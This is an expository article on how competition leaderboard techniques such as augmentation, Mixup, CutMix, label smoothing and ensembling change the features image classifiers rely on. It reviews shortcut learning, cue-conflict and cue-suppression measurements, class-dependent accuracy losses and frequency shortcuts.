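# How score-raising techniques used on leaderboards change the features models rely on

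## Leaderboards, score-raising techniques and how feature reliance is measured

A machine-learning leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a fixed test, or by the votes of people who compare the models' answers. Competitors commonly use stronger training recipes, ensembles, test-time augmentation, pseudo-labels and fine-tuning on the benchmark to raise their scores, and these techniques usually work. But a score measures only how often a model is right on one test, and two models with the same score can use different evidence. For example, one X-ray classifier may depend on the diseased tissue and another on a mark that a particular hospital's equipment leaves on the scan. Feature reliance is how much a model's predictions depend on a given kind of evidence in the input. Researchers measure it by removing or changing that evidence and recording how the predictions change.

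### How a competition leaderboard works

The best-known competitions run on Kaggle, a platform founded in 2010 and owned by Google since 2017. An organiser publishes a training set (inputs with their correct answers), picks one metric, such as accuracy, and keeps the answers to a separate test set secret. Competitors train models, submit predictions or the code that produces them, and get a score.

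*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a study of records released by Kaggle, describes how the platform splits its test data in two. During a competition, a public leaderboard shows each competitor's best score on one part. Kaggle also scores every submission on the other part but hides the results until the deadline. The final ranking uses these hidden scores and is called the private leaderboard. The split is meant to protect this ranking from competitors who tune their models to the visible scores. On average, a participant's score moves by about 5–10% of the public score range between the two leaderboards.

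A ranking records only the order of the scores, so a very small margin can place one entry above another. Suppose the metric is accuracy, the test set has 10,000 images and a strong entry gets 90% of them right. The standard error of that entry's accuracy (roughly, how much it would vary if the organiser drew another 10,000 images from the same source) is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 10{,}000} = 0.003$, or 0.3 percentage points. The gap between two entries is steadier than either score alone, because both are tested on the same images and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Still, two entries that finish 0.1 points apart are separated by a net difference of only ten images.

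Scores are likely to bunch near the top because competitors all have the same training data and mostly the same starting models. Bull, a co-founder of the competition host DrivenData, writes in *What wins data competitions?*, a commentary on the winners of 2022 and 2023, that competitors don't train from scratch, do custom pretraining or use novel architectures, probably for lack of time and computing power. That leaves them to compete by combining small improvements.

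### The techniques and how common they are

A training recipe is the combination of data augmentation, regularisation and schedule that a competitor uses to train a fixed architecture. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the data, such as cropped, recoloured or blended images. Regularisation adds penalties or noise to keep a network from fitting its training labels too closely.

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models by averaging or voting. The models usually differ in architecture, random starting point or training data, so that they make mistakes on different inputs.

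Test-time augmentation (TTA) averages one model's predictions over altered copies of the same input, such as an image and its mirror image. It needs no further training, only more computation for each prediction.

A pseudo-label is a label produced by a model that a competitor then uses to train the same model or another one. Pseudo-labels turn unlabelled data into extra training data, but a model trained on them may learn the errors they contain.

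Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower task or dataset. Competitors typically download a network that someone else trained on a very large collection of images or text, then continue training it on the competition's data.

The broadest evidence on what winners use comes from Bönisch and Losaria, who ran a language model over 4,419 solution write-ups, mostly by top-ranking teams, and counted the technologies in them. EfficientNet (a family of image networks), LightGBM (a library for building ensembles of decision trees), data augmentation and ensemble methods were mentioned most often. Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, and label smoothing, which makes the training labels less than fully certain, also appeared; both are common in training recipes. A mention is weak evidence of use, since teams also write about what failed. Bull gives no counts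 but reports similar practices. He writes that augmentation is common in computer vision, that TTA appears in winning solutions "sometimes", and that pretrained models are essential for images and text. If hardly anyone trains from scratch, fine-tuning must be close to universal on those tasks.

Narrower reviews cover pseudo-labelling. In *Secret Ingredients Found in Kaggle Competitions from 2021 to 2023*, Badillo and Marquez analyse 27 write-ups from nine text competitions, and pseudo-labelling is one of the four concepts they credit with improving winners' scores. According to the *BirdCLEF 2025 solutions review*, the leading teams in that contest, which involved identifying animals from sound recordings, converged on pseudo-labelling, heavy augmentation and ensembles. So augmentation and ensembling look routine, pseudo-labelling is common at least in text and audio, and TTA is an occasional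 extra. Neither Bull nor Bönisch and Losaria report the share of winners who used each technique, so their reviews don't support percentages.

These techniques act in different places, and that matters for what they can do to feature reliance. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Recipes, pseudo-labelling and fine-tuning all change $\theta$. They can make a network sensitive to evidence that it used to ignore, or the reverse. Ensembling and TTA leave the weights alone and build a new predictor out of existing ones:

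$$F_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_{\theta_m}(x), \qquad F_{\text{TTA}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\theta}(t_k(x)),$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the alterations. Any change in reliance has to come from the averaging: some dependencies cancel, and those that all the terms share stay. Ranking touches neither the weights nor the predictor. It changes which of the submitted models wins the prize and gets copied or deployed.

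Each of these needs a different experiment. To learn what a recipe does, researchers train the same architecture with two different recipes and compare the resulting networks. To study an ensemble, they compare it with its own members. To test a claim about ranking, they need scores and reliance measurements for many models. Winning entries usually combine several techniques, so we can learn little about the effect of any one technique from a competition's final score.

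### Core features and shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images that followed the same pattern, but when the researchers moved the objects around, its performance dropped to random guessing. It had learned to classify the objects by their location instead of their shape.

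Shape is the core feature in this task, meaning that it defines the task and stays predictive when conditions change. Location is a shortcut (many researchers also call this a spurious feature), meaning that it predicts the label in the training and test data but stops doing so when conditions change.

The ordinary test could not have revealed the problem, because at least three rules pass it: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). All three give the right answer on in-distribution data, meaning data drawn like the training data, so they get the same score. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help, because it only adds more images on which the rules agree. Telling the rules apart requires out-of-distribution data, which is drawn differently, so that the features no longer all indicate the same answer. Random object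 sizes would expose the pixel-counting rule, and random positions would expose the location rule, which this network learned. Robustness here means how well accuracy holds up on such data.

Some competitions build this kind of shift into the test. BirdCLEF 2025 supplied recordings of individual animals for training and tested on five-second clips from unattended microphones. This helps only with shortcuts that stop working under that particular shift.

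Real shortcuts rarely match the label perfectly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that when a core feature and a shortcut are correlated, even the statistically optimal classifier puts some weight on the shortcut. Some shortcut use can therefore raise a model's score on an in-distribution test.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In the paper's running example, a classifier should separate waterbirds from landbirds by the look of the bird, but most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them.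 If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage would be spurious.

The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, from ones that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, because an accurate sample of the world contains that correlation too.

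### Ways of measuring reliance

Measurement is cleanest when researchers build the data themselves. Hermann and colleagues generated inputs from two hidden quantities, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$, and could set two properties of each. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input; the simplest way to raise it is to scale the feature up. After training, they probed each model on a 30-by-30 grid covering all combinations of the two quantities, and computed

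$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of probes and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's decision on probe $i$, coded 0 or 1. A model that follows only the shortcut scores $+1$, and one that follows only the core feature scores $-1$. Since some use of the shortcut can be optimal, they then subtract the reliance of the optimal classifier and call the remainder shortcut bias.

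When a shortcut was right 85% of the time and a core feature was right 90% of the time, networks over-relied on the shortcut once it was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks therefore don't always rely on the most predictive feature, which is part of why a good score is poor evidence about which features a model uses. In a version with images, the researchers made one feature more available by making one object larger than the other, and the network again tended to rely on the larger object even when it was less predictive.

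Nobody has the hidden quantities behind a photograph, so tests on natural images have to manipulate the picture. The best-known test uses cue-conflict images, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CNNs are convolutional neural networks, long the standard type for images.) They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, and combined them by style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the surface statistics of another. The result was 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Human observers saw each one for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same images. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture,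 the score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Humans scored 95.9%, and a standard ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22%. The score excludes answers that match neither cue.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on silhouettes, and the networks performed poorly. That could mean they made weak use of shape, or just that the input was unfamiliar, since networks perform poorly on many kinds of images unlike their training data. Style transfer let the researchers set shape and texture cues against each other while keeping the images closer to natural ones.

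A suppression test removes one cue from an ordinary image and leaves the others as intact as possible. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use the ratio

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the cue removed}}{\text{accuracy on the original images}}.$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% when a feature is removed has a ratio of 0.5, and a low ratio means heavy reliance on that feature. The researchers remove shape by cutting each image into a grid of patches and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid destroys the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also destroys the form of the parts. They remove texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping edges fairly sharp, and remove colour by converting the image to greyscale. A model that guesses among 16 categories still gets about 6%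 right, so its ratio stays above 0. For comparisons across datasets, they rescale the ratio so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on unaltered images counts as 1.

Suppression can fail to detect a model's reliance on redundant cues. If fur and outline each suffice to identify a cat, removing either one doesn't change accuracy, so both ratios come out near 1 even though the model uses both cues. Removing two cues at a time partly solves this. When Burgert and colleagues did this on natural-image datasets, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and close to zero with only colour.

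Both methods need a researcher who already suspects a particular cue. Counterfactual images can reveal cues that nobody listed. A counterfactual image is a realistic altered version of an image that changes a classifier's output. Researchers usually make one by using an image-generating model to search for a small edit that changes the decision. If adding a drainage tube to a chest X-ray, with nothing else changed, switches the output from "healthy" to "ill", the classifier uses the tube. The generator is the weak point because it may change several things at once and can't reveal a cue that it can't draw. Somebody also has to identify what the edits have in common, across enough images to rule out an oddity.

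Attribution maps take less work to produce. They colour each pixel by an estimate of how much it contributed to the output, for example from how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. A map can show that a classifier is responding to the corner of a scan where the hospital's mark sits, but not which property of that area matters. A bright patch over a cat could mean that the model uses the fur, the outline or the colour, since all of them occupy the same pixels. Attribution methods also define "contribution" differently, so they can produce different maps for the same prediction. A map is therefore best treated as a hint about which cue to remove next.

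### Objections to cue-conflict tests

For several years, the cue-conflict score was the default measure of which features image models rely on. In September 2025, Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to how the test works.

Their first complaint is that the texture cue also carries colour and pieces of shape, such as contours and parts of silhouettes. In the original materials, the "texture" image for a man-made object was often many copies of the object side by side. A bottle texture, for example, consists of small bottles, so a model may answer "bottle" because of bottle-shaped parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, later tested whether the cues separate shape from texture by comparing accuracy on the stylised cues with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the supposed shape cue tracked accuracy on edge drawings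 but not on silhouettes, and accuracy on the supposed texture cue was correlated with the shape measures when it should not have been.

The texture also covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only the object. CNNs pool local evidence from across the image, so they receive more evidence for the texture class. This objection has the best experimental support. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) made the backgrounds of cue-conflict images white, then restored the texture in steps. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) found that masking the background raised shape-bias scores by as much as retraining on stylised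 images did, even though masking neither changes the network nor adds shape information to the image. This result also fits the finding on object size by Hermann and colleagues that networks more often follow the cue that covers more of the image, whatever they would do with balanced cues.

The remaining objection is that participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. Kim and colleagues give another reason to distrust the human figure. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, and people would struggle to choose a texture they can't name. Even so, people probably do prefer shape overall. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, where the buttons had written names, people kept 98% of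 their accuracy without texture and 76% with finely shuffled patches.

The objection about icons affects only the comparison between people and networks. The other two affect every network's score, but they would matter less if they shifted all scores by the same amount, because recipes could still be compared. The original study also took some care, using only object and texture images that all four tested networks classified correctly before mixing. But Burgert and colleagues also raise a more basic problem. A forced choice shows which cue a model follows when two cues disagree, which they seldom do in ordinary photographs, and the model may follow that cue because it is more conspicuous. A model could still depend heavily on the other cue, and the test does not measure reliance on colour.

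Kim and colleagues criticise how the shape-bias score is calculated. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture but no better at recognising shape. They produced an example by quantising ResNets (storing the networks' numbers with fewer bits). As precision fell, the cue-conflict score rose, while the networks became less sensitive to both cues on Kim and colleagues' own test images. Restricting the answers to 16 categories also makes the networks look better at recognising both cues. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories allowed, the CNNs identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%; with the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Even then, about half of the networks' answers matched neither cue and were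 excluded from the score.

Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate, cleaner images and measures how high the model ranks the correct label among all categories. Sensitivity to shape is the average of $1/r$ over the images, where $r$ is the rank of the correct shape label. Sensitivity to texture is calculated the same way, using the rank of the correct texture label. The same baseline ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on cue-conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones, so the choice of test makes a large difference. However, the case for the new test is somewhat circular. Kim and colleagues validate it partly by checking that training methods that should increase the use of shape raise its shape score. Whether those methods have that effect is one of the things a reliance measure is supposed to find out.

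They also criticize the suppression test for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still depending on a ratio. The criticism about texture is fair, and Burgert and colleagues concede it. They found that the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture signal in place, so a high ratio after filtering can't prove that a network doesn't rely on texture. The criticism about ratios seems weaker. Relative accuracy divides by the model's ordinary accuracy and doesn't compare one cue with another, so a decline in the use of texture can't be mistaken for an increase in the use of shape.

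A more serious worry for any study of training recipes, which Burgert and colleagues list among their limitations, is that some augmentations resemble the alterations in the test. Cutout, for instance, blanks out patches of the training images, which is somewhat like shuffling them. A network trained with Cutout may keep its accuracy on shuffled images because it is used to broken-up pictures, while its reliance on local shape in intact photographs could be unchanged.

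## Training recipes: augmentation, regularisation and longer schedules

A new training recipe can raise a network's score by several points without changing its architecture. Burgert and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 trained with different recipes. They trained the standard version for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), with random cropping and mirroring as the only augmentation, and it classified 74.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The modern version, which they downloaded already trained, reaches 80.4%. It was trained for 600 epochs, and its recipe adds random changes of colour and geometry, randomly erased patches, Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing.

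Most of these techniques change which evidence predicts the label during training, so they probably also change which features networks rely on. The direction of the change is harder to guess, and two measures give opposite results on whether modern recipes make networks more like people.

### How the ingredients change the training signal

At each training step, a network assigns a probability to every class, a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the label, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A cue gains influence if it helps reduce the loss on many images. An augmentation can weaken that influence by removing the cue from some images or by varying it independently of the label.

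Random cropping cuts a rectangle out of the image and enlarges it to full size. In the usual setting, the rectangle can cover as little as 8% of the image. A crop of a dog may contain only its flank and one leg but is still labelled "dog". Many crops lose the outline, but nearly all keep some fur, so texture becomes the more dependable cue. Cropping also moves objects around the frame, which makes their location less useful as a cue.

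Colour distortion randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of training images. A yellow taxi can turn green or purple, so yellow stops predicting "taxi", but the outline is as informative as before. Texture also keeps its pattern of light and dark, though not its original colours.

Mixup blends two training images $x$ and $x'$ and blends their labels $y$ and $y'$ in the same proportion:

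$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y',$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a cat blended with a lorry should get 70% "cat" and 30% "lorry". Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, prove that this is equivalent to keeping only the first image's label and drawing $\lambda$ from $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\alpha)$ instead. The mean of that distribution is $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the value in the modern recipe above, the labelled image therefore makes up 86% of the blend on average, and the other image acts as noise. Every cue becomes fainter and has to compete with cues for another class. Nothing in the formula obviously favours shape over texture.

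CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and sets the label by area, so a dog picture with a quarter of its area replaced by part of a lorry picture is labelled 75% "dog". This often breaks an object's outline, which rewards the model for recognising the object from its parts or surface. If the rectangle contains a shortcut, such as a hospital's mark, the mixed label shifts towards the class that the mark predicts, so the correlation remains. Mixup also preserves such correlations.

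Label smoothing changes only the label. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$, and every other class gets $\varepsilon/K$. On ImageNet, with $K = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a network trained on ordinary labels can always reduce its loss by becoming more confident in the correct class. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the raw score of the correct class exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.9001/0.0001) \approx 9.1$, and a larger gap raises the loss. The images stay the same, so no cue becomes more or less predictive. Smoothing limits how confident a network gets from whatever cues it uses, and any effect on which cues it uses would have to be indirect.

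Li and colleagues also offer a theory of why these alterations help. In their model, each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aeroplane, and either is enough to identify it. Most training images contain both features, and a few mainly contain one. A simple three-layer network trained on unaltered images learns only one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. Once the network can classify nearly all the images correctly with that feature, too little loss remains for it to learn the other. It is then wrong about half the time on test images with a single feature. If an augmentation removes one feature often enough during training, the network has to learn both, and it classifies the single-feature images correctly.

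In the theory, mixing instead makes the network learn its features more strongly. If mixing weakens an image's own features by an amount $C_2$ and strengthens features of other classes by $C_3$, the network has to strengthen what it learns by a factor of at least $0.6/(0.6 - C_2 - C_3)$, which equals 3 when both amounts are 0.2. CutMix both removes and mixes features, so it should bring both benefits. In an experiment with VGG-16, an older CNN, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, accuracy was 63.7% without augmentation, 67.4% with Mixup, 69.3% with cropping, 71.4% with cropping and Mixup together, and 71.5% with CutMix. The order fits the theory, but accuracy alone can't confirm that the networks learned more features.

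The theory also assumes that both features are genuine, but the proof would work equally well if one were the aeroplane's tail and the other a photographer's watermark. Cropping out either one would force the network to learn the other. So even if augmentation does make networks use more kinds of evidence, some of the additional evidence may be shortcuts.

### Early experiments on texture bias

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reported the first systematic measurements. Training a ResNet-50 on random crops instead of centre crops lowered its shape bias on the cue-conflict test from 28.4% to 19.5% and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%. Three other architectures also lost shape bias and gained accuracy. The ResNet-50 gave shape answers on fewer images (11.7%, down from 16.3%) and texture answers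 on more (48.4%, up from 41.1%), so the fall in shape bias isn't an artefact of the ratio.

Cropping is therefore a fairly clear case of a technique that raises scores but shifts a network from shape towards texture, at least when the two conflict. Some other augmentations shifted the random-crop network back towards shape. Colour distortion raised its shape bias to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and noise to 30.7%, while Cutout made little difference, at 21.4%. Colour distortion and Cutout each raised accuracy by 0.3 points, while blur and noise lowered it by about one.

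Hermann and colleagues then combined the augmentations. Colour distortion, blur and noise together gave a shape bias of 36.1% and an accuracy of 75.9%. Also requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image gave 48.7% and 73.5%, and then applying the augmentations to more of the images gave 55.2% and 72.0%. Tripling the schedule from 90 to 270 epochs raised shape bias further, to 62.2%, and lowered accuracy to 71.1%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to about 30% over the series, with no gain from the last two steps. Changes to the learning rate and to weight decay, a regulariser that penalises large weights, produced a similar trade-off between shape bias and accuracy.

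One comparison in the same study suggests that a high score does not require texture bias. Hermann and colleagues trained a supervised ResNet-50 with the augmentations and long schedule of SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images. It had a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 21.9% and 75.8% for an ordinary supervised network tested in the same way.

The researchers also found that texture-biased networks hold more information about shape than is evident from their answers. A simple classifier given the activations of a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images. A training recipe could therefore change a network's answers by changing how heavily the network weights features it already extracts.

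### Forty-eight versions of one network

The most controlled comparison of recipes is in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024). It compares 48 ResNet-50s with exactly the same architecture and no training data beyond ImageNet, which differ only in how they were trained. Ten come from modern recipes. The others include 12 trained with special augmentations, 15 from a series on adversarial training (training on images with tiny alterations chosen to cause errors), and three trained on stylised images, which have the texture of paintings. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test on one system, because published scores often depend on details such as how software resizes images.

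Shape bias fell as accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose, and no other regular pattern was found for it. It is 0.21 for the original recipe, compared with 0.13 for A3 and 0.17 for Torchvision V2, two modern recipes. The table below covers these three networks and one trained only on stylised images. All columns except shape bias are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corrupted photographs | Cartoons, paintings, toys | Sketches |
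|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| A3 | 0.13 | 77.6 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 24.6 |
| Torchvision V2 | 0.17 | 80.3 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 |

Torchvision V2 is more texture-biased than the original recipe but also more robust, which suggests that texture bias is not what makes networks fragile. It scores 9 points higher on photographs with added noise, blur or bad weather, and 4 to 5 points higher on two sets of drawings and other renditions, which lack the usual textures. Nine of the ten modern recipes beat the original on all three tests. The exception, A3, has a higher ImageNet score but almost no gain elsewhere. The network trained on stylised images has by far the highest shape bias of the four and does well on sketches, but it is no better than the original on corrupted photographs.

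Gavrikov and Keuper also tested two other biases, reliance on coarse or fine detail and sensitivity to noise at particular scales. Like shape bias, these didn't predict generalisation on every test, and Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias can. ImageNet accuracy was a better predictor. It didn't correlate with results on stylised images or adversarial attacks, but its average correlation with the other tests was 0.79. So for training recipes, the leaderboard score is a reasonable guide to several kinds of robustness, while shape bias is a poor one.

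A competitor who picked networks by ImageNet score would still miss some of the best ones. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two augmentations that together distort the training images heavily, had the highest accuracy of all 48 on corrupted photographs (59.5%), renditions (46.8%) and sketches (32.6%). Its ImageNet accuracy was 75.8%, slightly below that of the original recipe. Training on distorted images may explain part of its lead on corrupted photographs, but wouldn't explain its lead on sketches so easily.

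The overall correlation between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy doesn't estimate what happens when a competitor improves a recipe, because much of the spread in both comes from the adversarial-training series. In that series, stronger attacks during training raise shape bias and eventually cut ImageNet accuracy from about 76% to 55%. No leaderboard competitor would submit the extreme networks. The modern recipes' low shape bias is still informative on its own.

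The collection allows one clean test of schedule length. It includes a network trained for 90 epochs and another trained for 180, both with PixMix, an augmentation that mixes patterned pictures such as fractals into the training images. Doubling the schedule raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.4% to 78.1% and on corrupted photographs from 51.9% to 53.0%, but lowered accuracy on stylised images from 45.0% to 40.3%. In the experiment by Hermann and colleagues, longer training strengthened shape bias. Interpreting such pairs is risky with one network per condition, but a plausible explanation is that a longer schedule amplifies whichever features the augmentations favour.

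### What happens when a cue is removed

Burgert and colleagues ran their suppression test on 800 images from 16 everyday categories and gave the same images to 20 people. These are the shares of accuracy that survived the loss of each cue, in per cent:

| | Overall outline removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
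| Modern ResNet-50 | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |

The modern recipe brings the network closer to people in every column, with the largest change for local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. This seems to contradict Gavrikov and Keuper. Different recipes can't be the main reason, because the modern ResNet-50 here and nine of the ten modern recipes in their study come from the same line of work by Wightman, Touvron and Jégou.

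Removing a cue and setting two cues in conflict test different things, so a network can become less dependent on each cue and more texture-biased at the same time. Suppose a network recognises an object when its total evidence reaches 1.0. An older network gets 0.6 from shape and 0.7 from texture, so removing either one causes an error. A newer network gets 1.1 from shape and 1.5 from texture, so it can lose either one and still be right. But when shape and texture point to different classes, texture leads by 0.4 in the newer network, compared with 0.1 in the older one, so the newer network will choose the texture class more consistently.

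Some of the jump from 28% to 62% may reflect better use of texture, because Burgert and colleagues remove local shape by shuffling the pieces of an image, which leaves the texture inside each piece untouched. A network that could identify a leopard from its spots alone would do very well on shuffled images, and it would also classify a cue-conflict image by its texture. A shift from shape to texture can't explain the whole jump, though, because the modern network also performs better when texture is reduced.

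Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. This rule could distort a comparison between recipes, because label smoothing and Mixup make networks less confident. When the researchers accepted the top-ranked answer instead, the two networks scored 36% and 67% on local shape, a gap about as large as before.

A bigger problem is that, as already mentioned, shuffled test images resemble the output of some augmentations, in this case CutMix with its misplaced rectangles. One control experiment partly addresses this by drawing the block edges of an eight-by-eight shuffle onto intact images, without moving the pieces. On these images, the standard network scored 0.54 and the modern one 0.55. When the pieces were shuffled, they scored 0.07 and 0.34. The modern network's advantage therefore doesn't come from tolerating stray edges, but it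 could still come from tolerating misplaced pieces.

The recipes of the other CNNs in the study give some reason to suspect that CutMix makes networks rely less on local shape. ConvNeXt and ConvNeXtV2, two newer architectures trained with CutMix at the same setting as the modern ResNet-50, kept 61% and 65% of their accuracy without local shape. EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV3 were trained with long schedules, Mixup and label smoothing but no CutMix, and kept 24%, 42% and 22% respectively. This is only a pattern across a handful of networks with different architectures, and the three without CutMix share many design features. Training one architecture with and without CutMix would settle the question, but Burgert and colleagues didn't do that, and they say the separate contributions of architecture and training remain to be worked out.

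The cue-conflict results suggest that modern recipes make a ResNet-50 more likely to follow texture when texture and shape disagree, but they don't show that it depends more on texture in ordinary photographs. The suppression results suggest that one modern recipe made a ResNet-50 less dependent on any single cue. The network may still recognise objects differently from people, since both can keep the same accuracy by using different evidence. The suppression results are more encouraging for leaderboard competitors, and they fit well with the robustness gains in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection.

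### Classes that lose accuracy

Mixing training images can raise average accuracy while making the network worse on some classes. In *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with and without mixing, five times each. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.8% with Mixup and to 78.5% with CutMix. But recall, the share of a class's images that the network gets right, fell in 332 of the 1,000 classes with Mixup and in 225 with CutMix. These classes lost about 2 percentage points of recall on average.

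Those counts probably overstate the damage. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a 2-point drop is a single image, and random variation between training runs would lower accuracy on some classes even if mixing had no effect on them. The larger losses are harder to attribute to chance. On CIFAR-100, Mixup lowered recall for dolphins by 6.7 points in one network while raising it for beetles by 7.3.

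To find out why Mixup harms some classes, Lee and colleagues blended images in varying proportions and gave them to an already trained network. In most cases, the harmed classes became unrecognisable with less blending than the classes Mixup helps. The blended label is then wrong in practice. For example, it assigns 60% to "dolphin" when little of the dolphin is still visible, so the network learns to look for dolphins where there is no good evidence of one. A simple change, leaving a random tenth of the training unmixed, reduced the number of affected classes from 332 to 316 for Mixup and from 225 to 187 for CutMix, and average accuracy rose slightly.

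Lee and colleagues cite a finding by Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun that cropping and colour changes also harm particular classes. This makes sense, because an alteration that removes a distraction from one class can remove the core feature of another. The same applies to whole fields. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with one basic recipe on different kinds of data, networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, networks for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to the loss of texture, and networks for several medical datasets depended heavily on colour. Colour distortion may therefore be harmless for recognising cars but harmful for grading stained tissue. A competitor who copies an ImageNet recipe into a medical contest is assuming that the features it alters don't matter there.

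### Frequency shortcuts

Some possible shortcuts are invisible to a person looking through the images. Mathematically, an image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up edges and fine grain. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a method to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. The method divides the frequencies into blocks, tries many random selections of 60% of the blocks, keeps the selections that work best for each class, and repeats with smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies are left. If the network still recognises more than a chosen share of a class's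 images from those alone, the class counts as having a shortcut.

When the threshold was half the images, a ResNet-50 had 33 such classes and CCT, a compact transformer, had 142. When it was 90%, each of the four networks tested had between one and three. The clearest example was "window screen". A small ResNet recognised 66% of the unaltered pictures and 94% of the filtered ones, so the information removed by the filter had apparently made recognition harder.

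The networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when tested on ordinary ImageNet images and corrupted photographs, but worse when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which survive noise and blur fairly well but are missing from cartoons. A network can therefore look robust on a benchmark of corrupted photographs because the shortcut is still present in the images.

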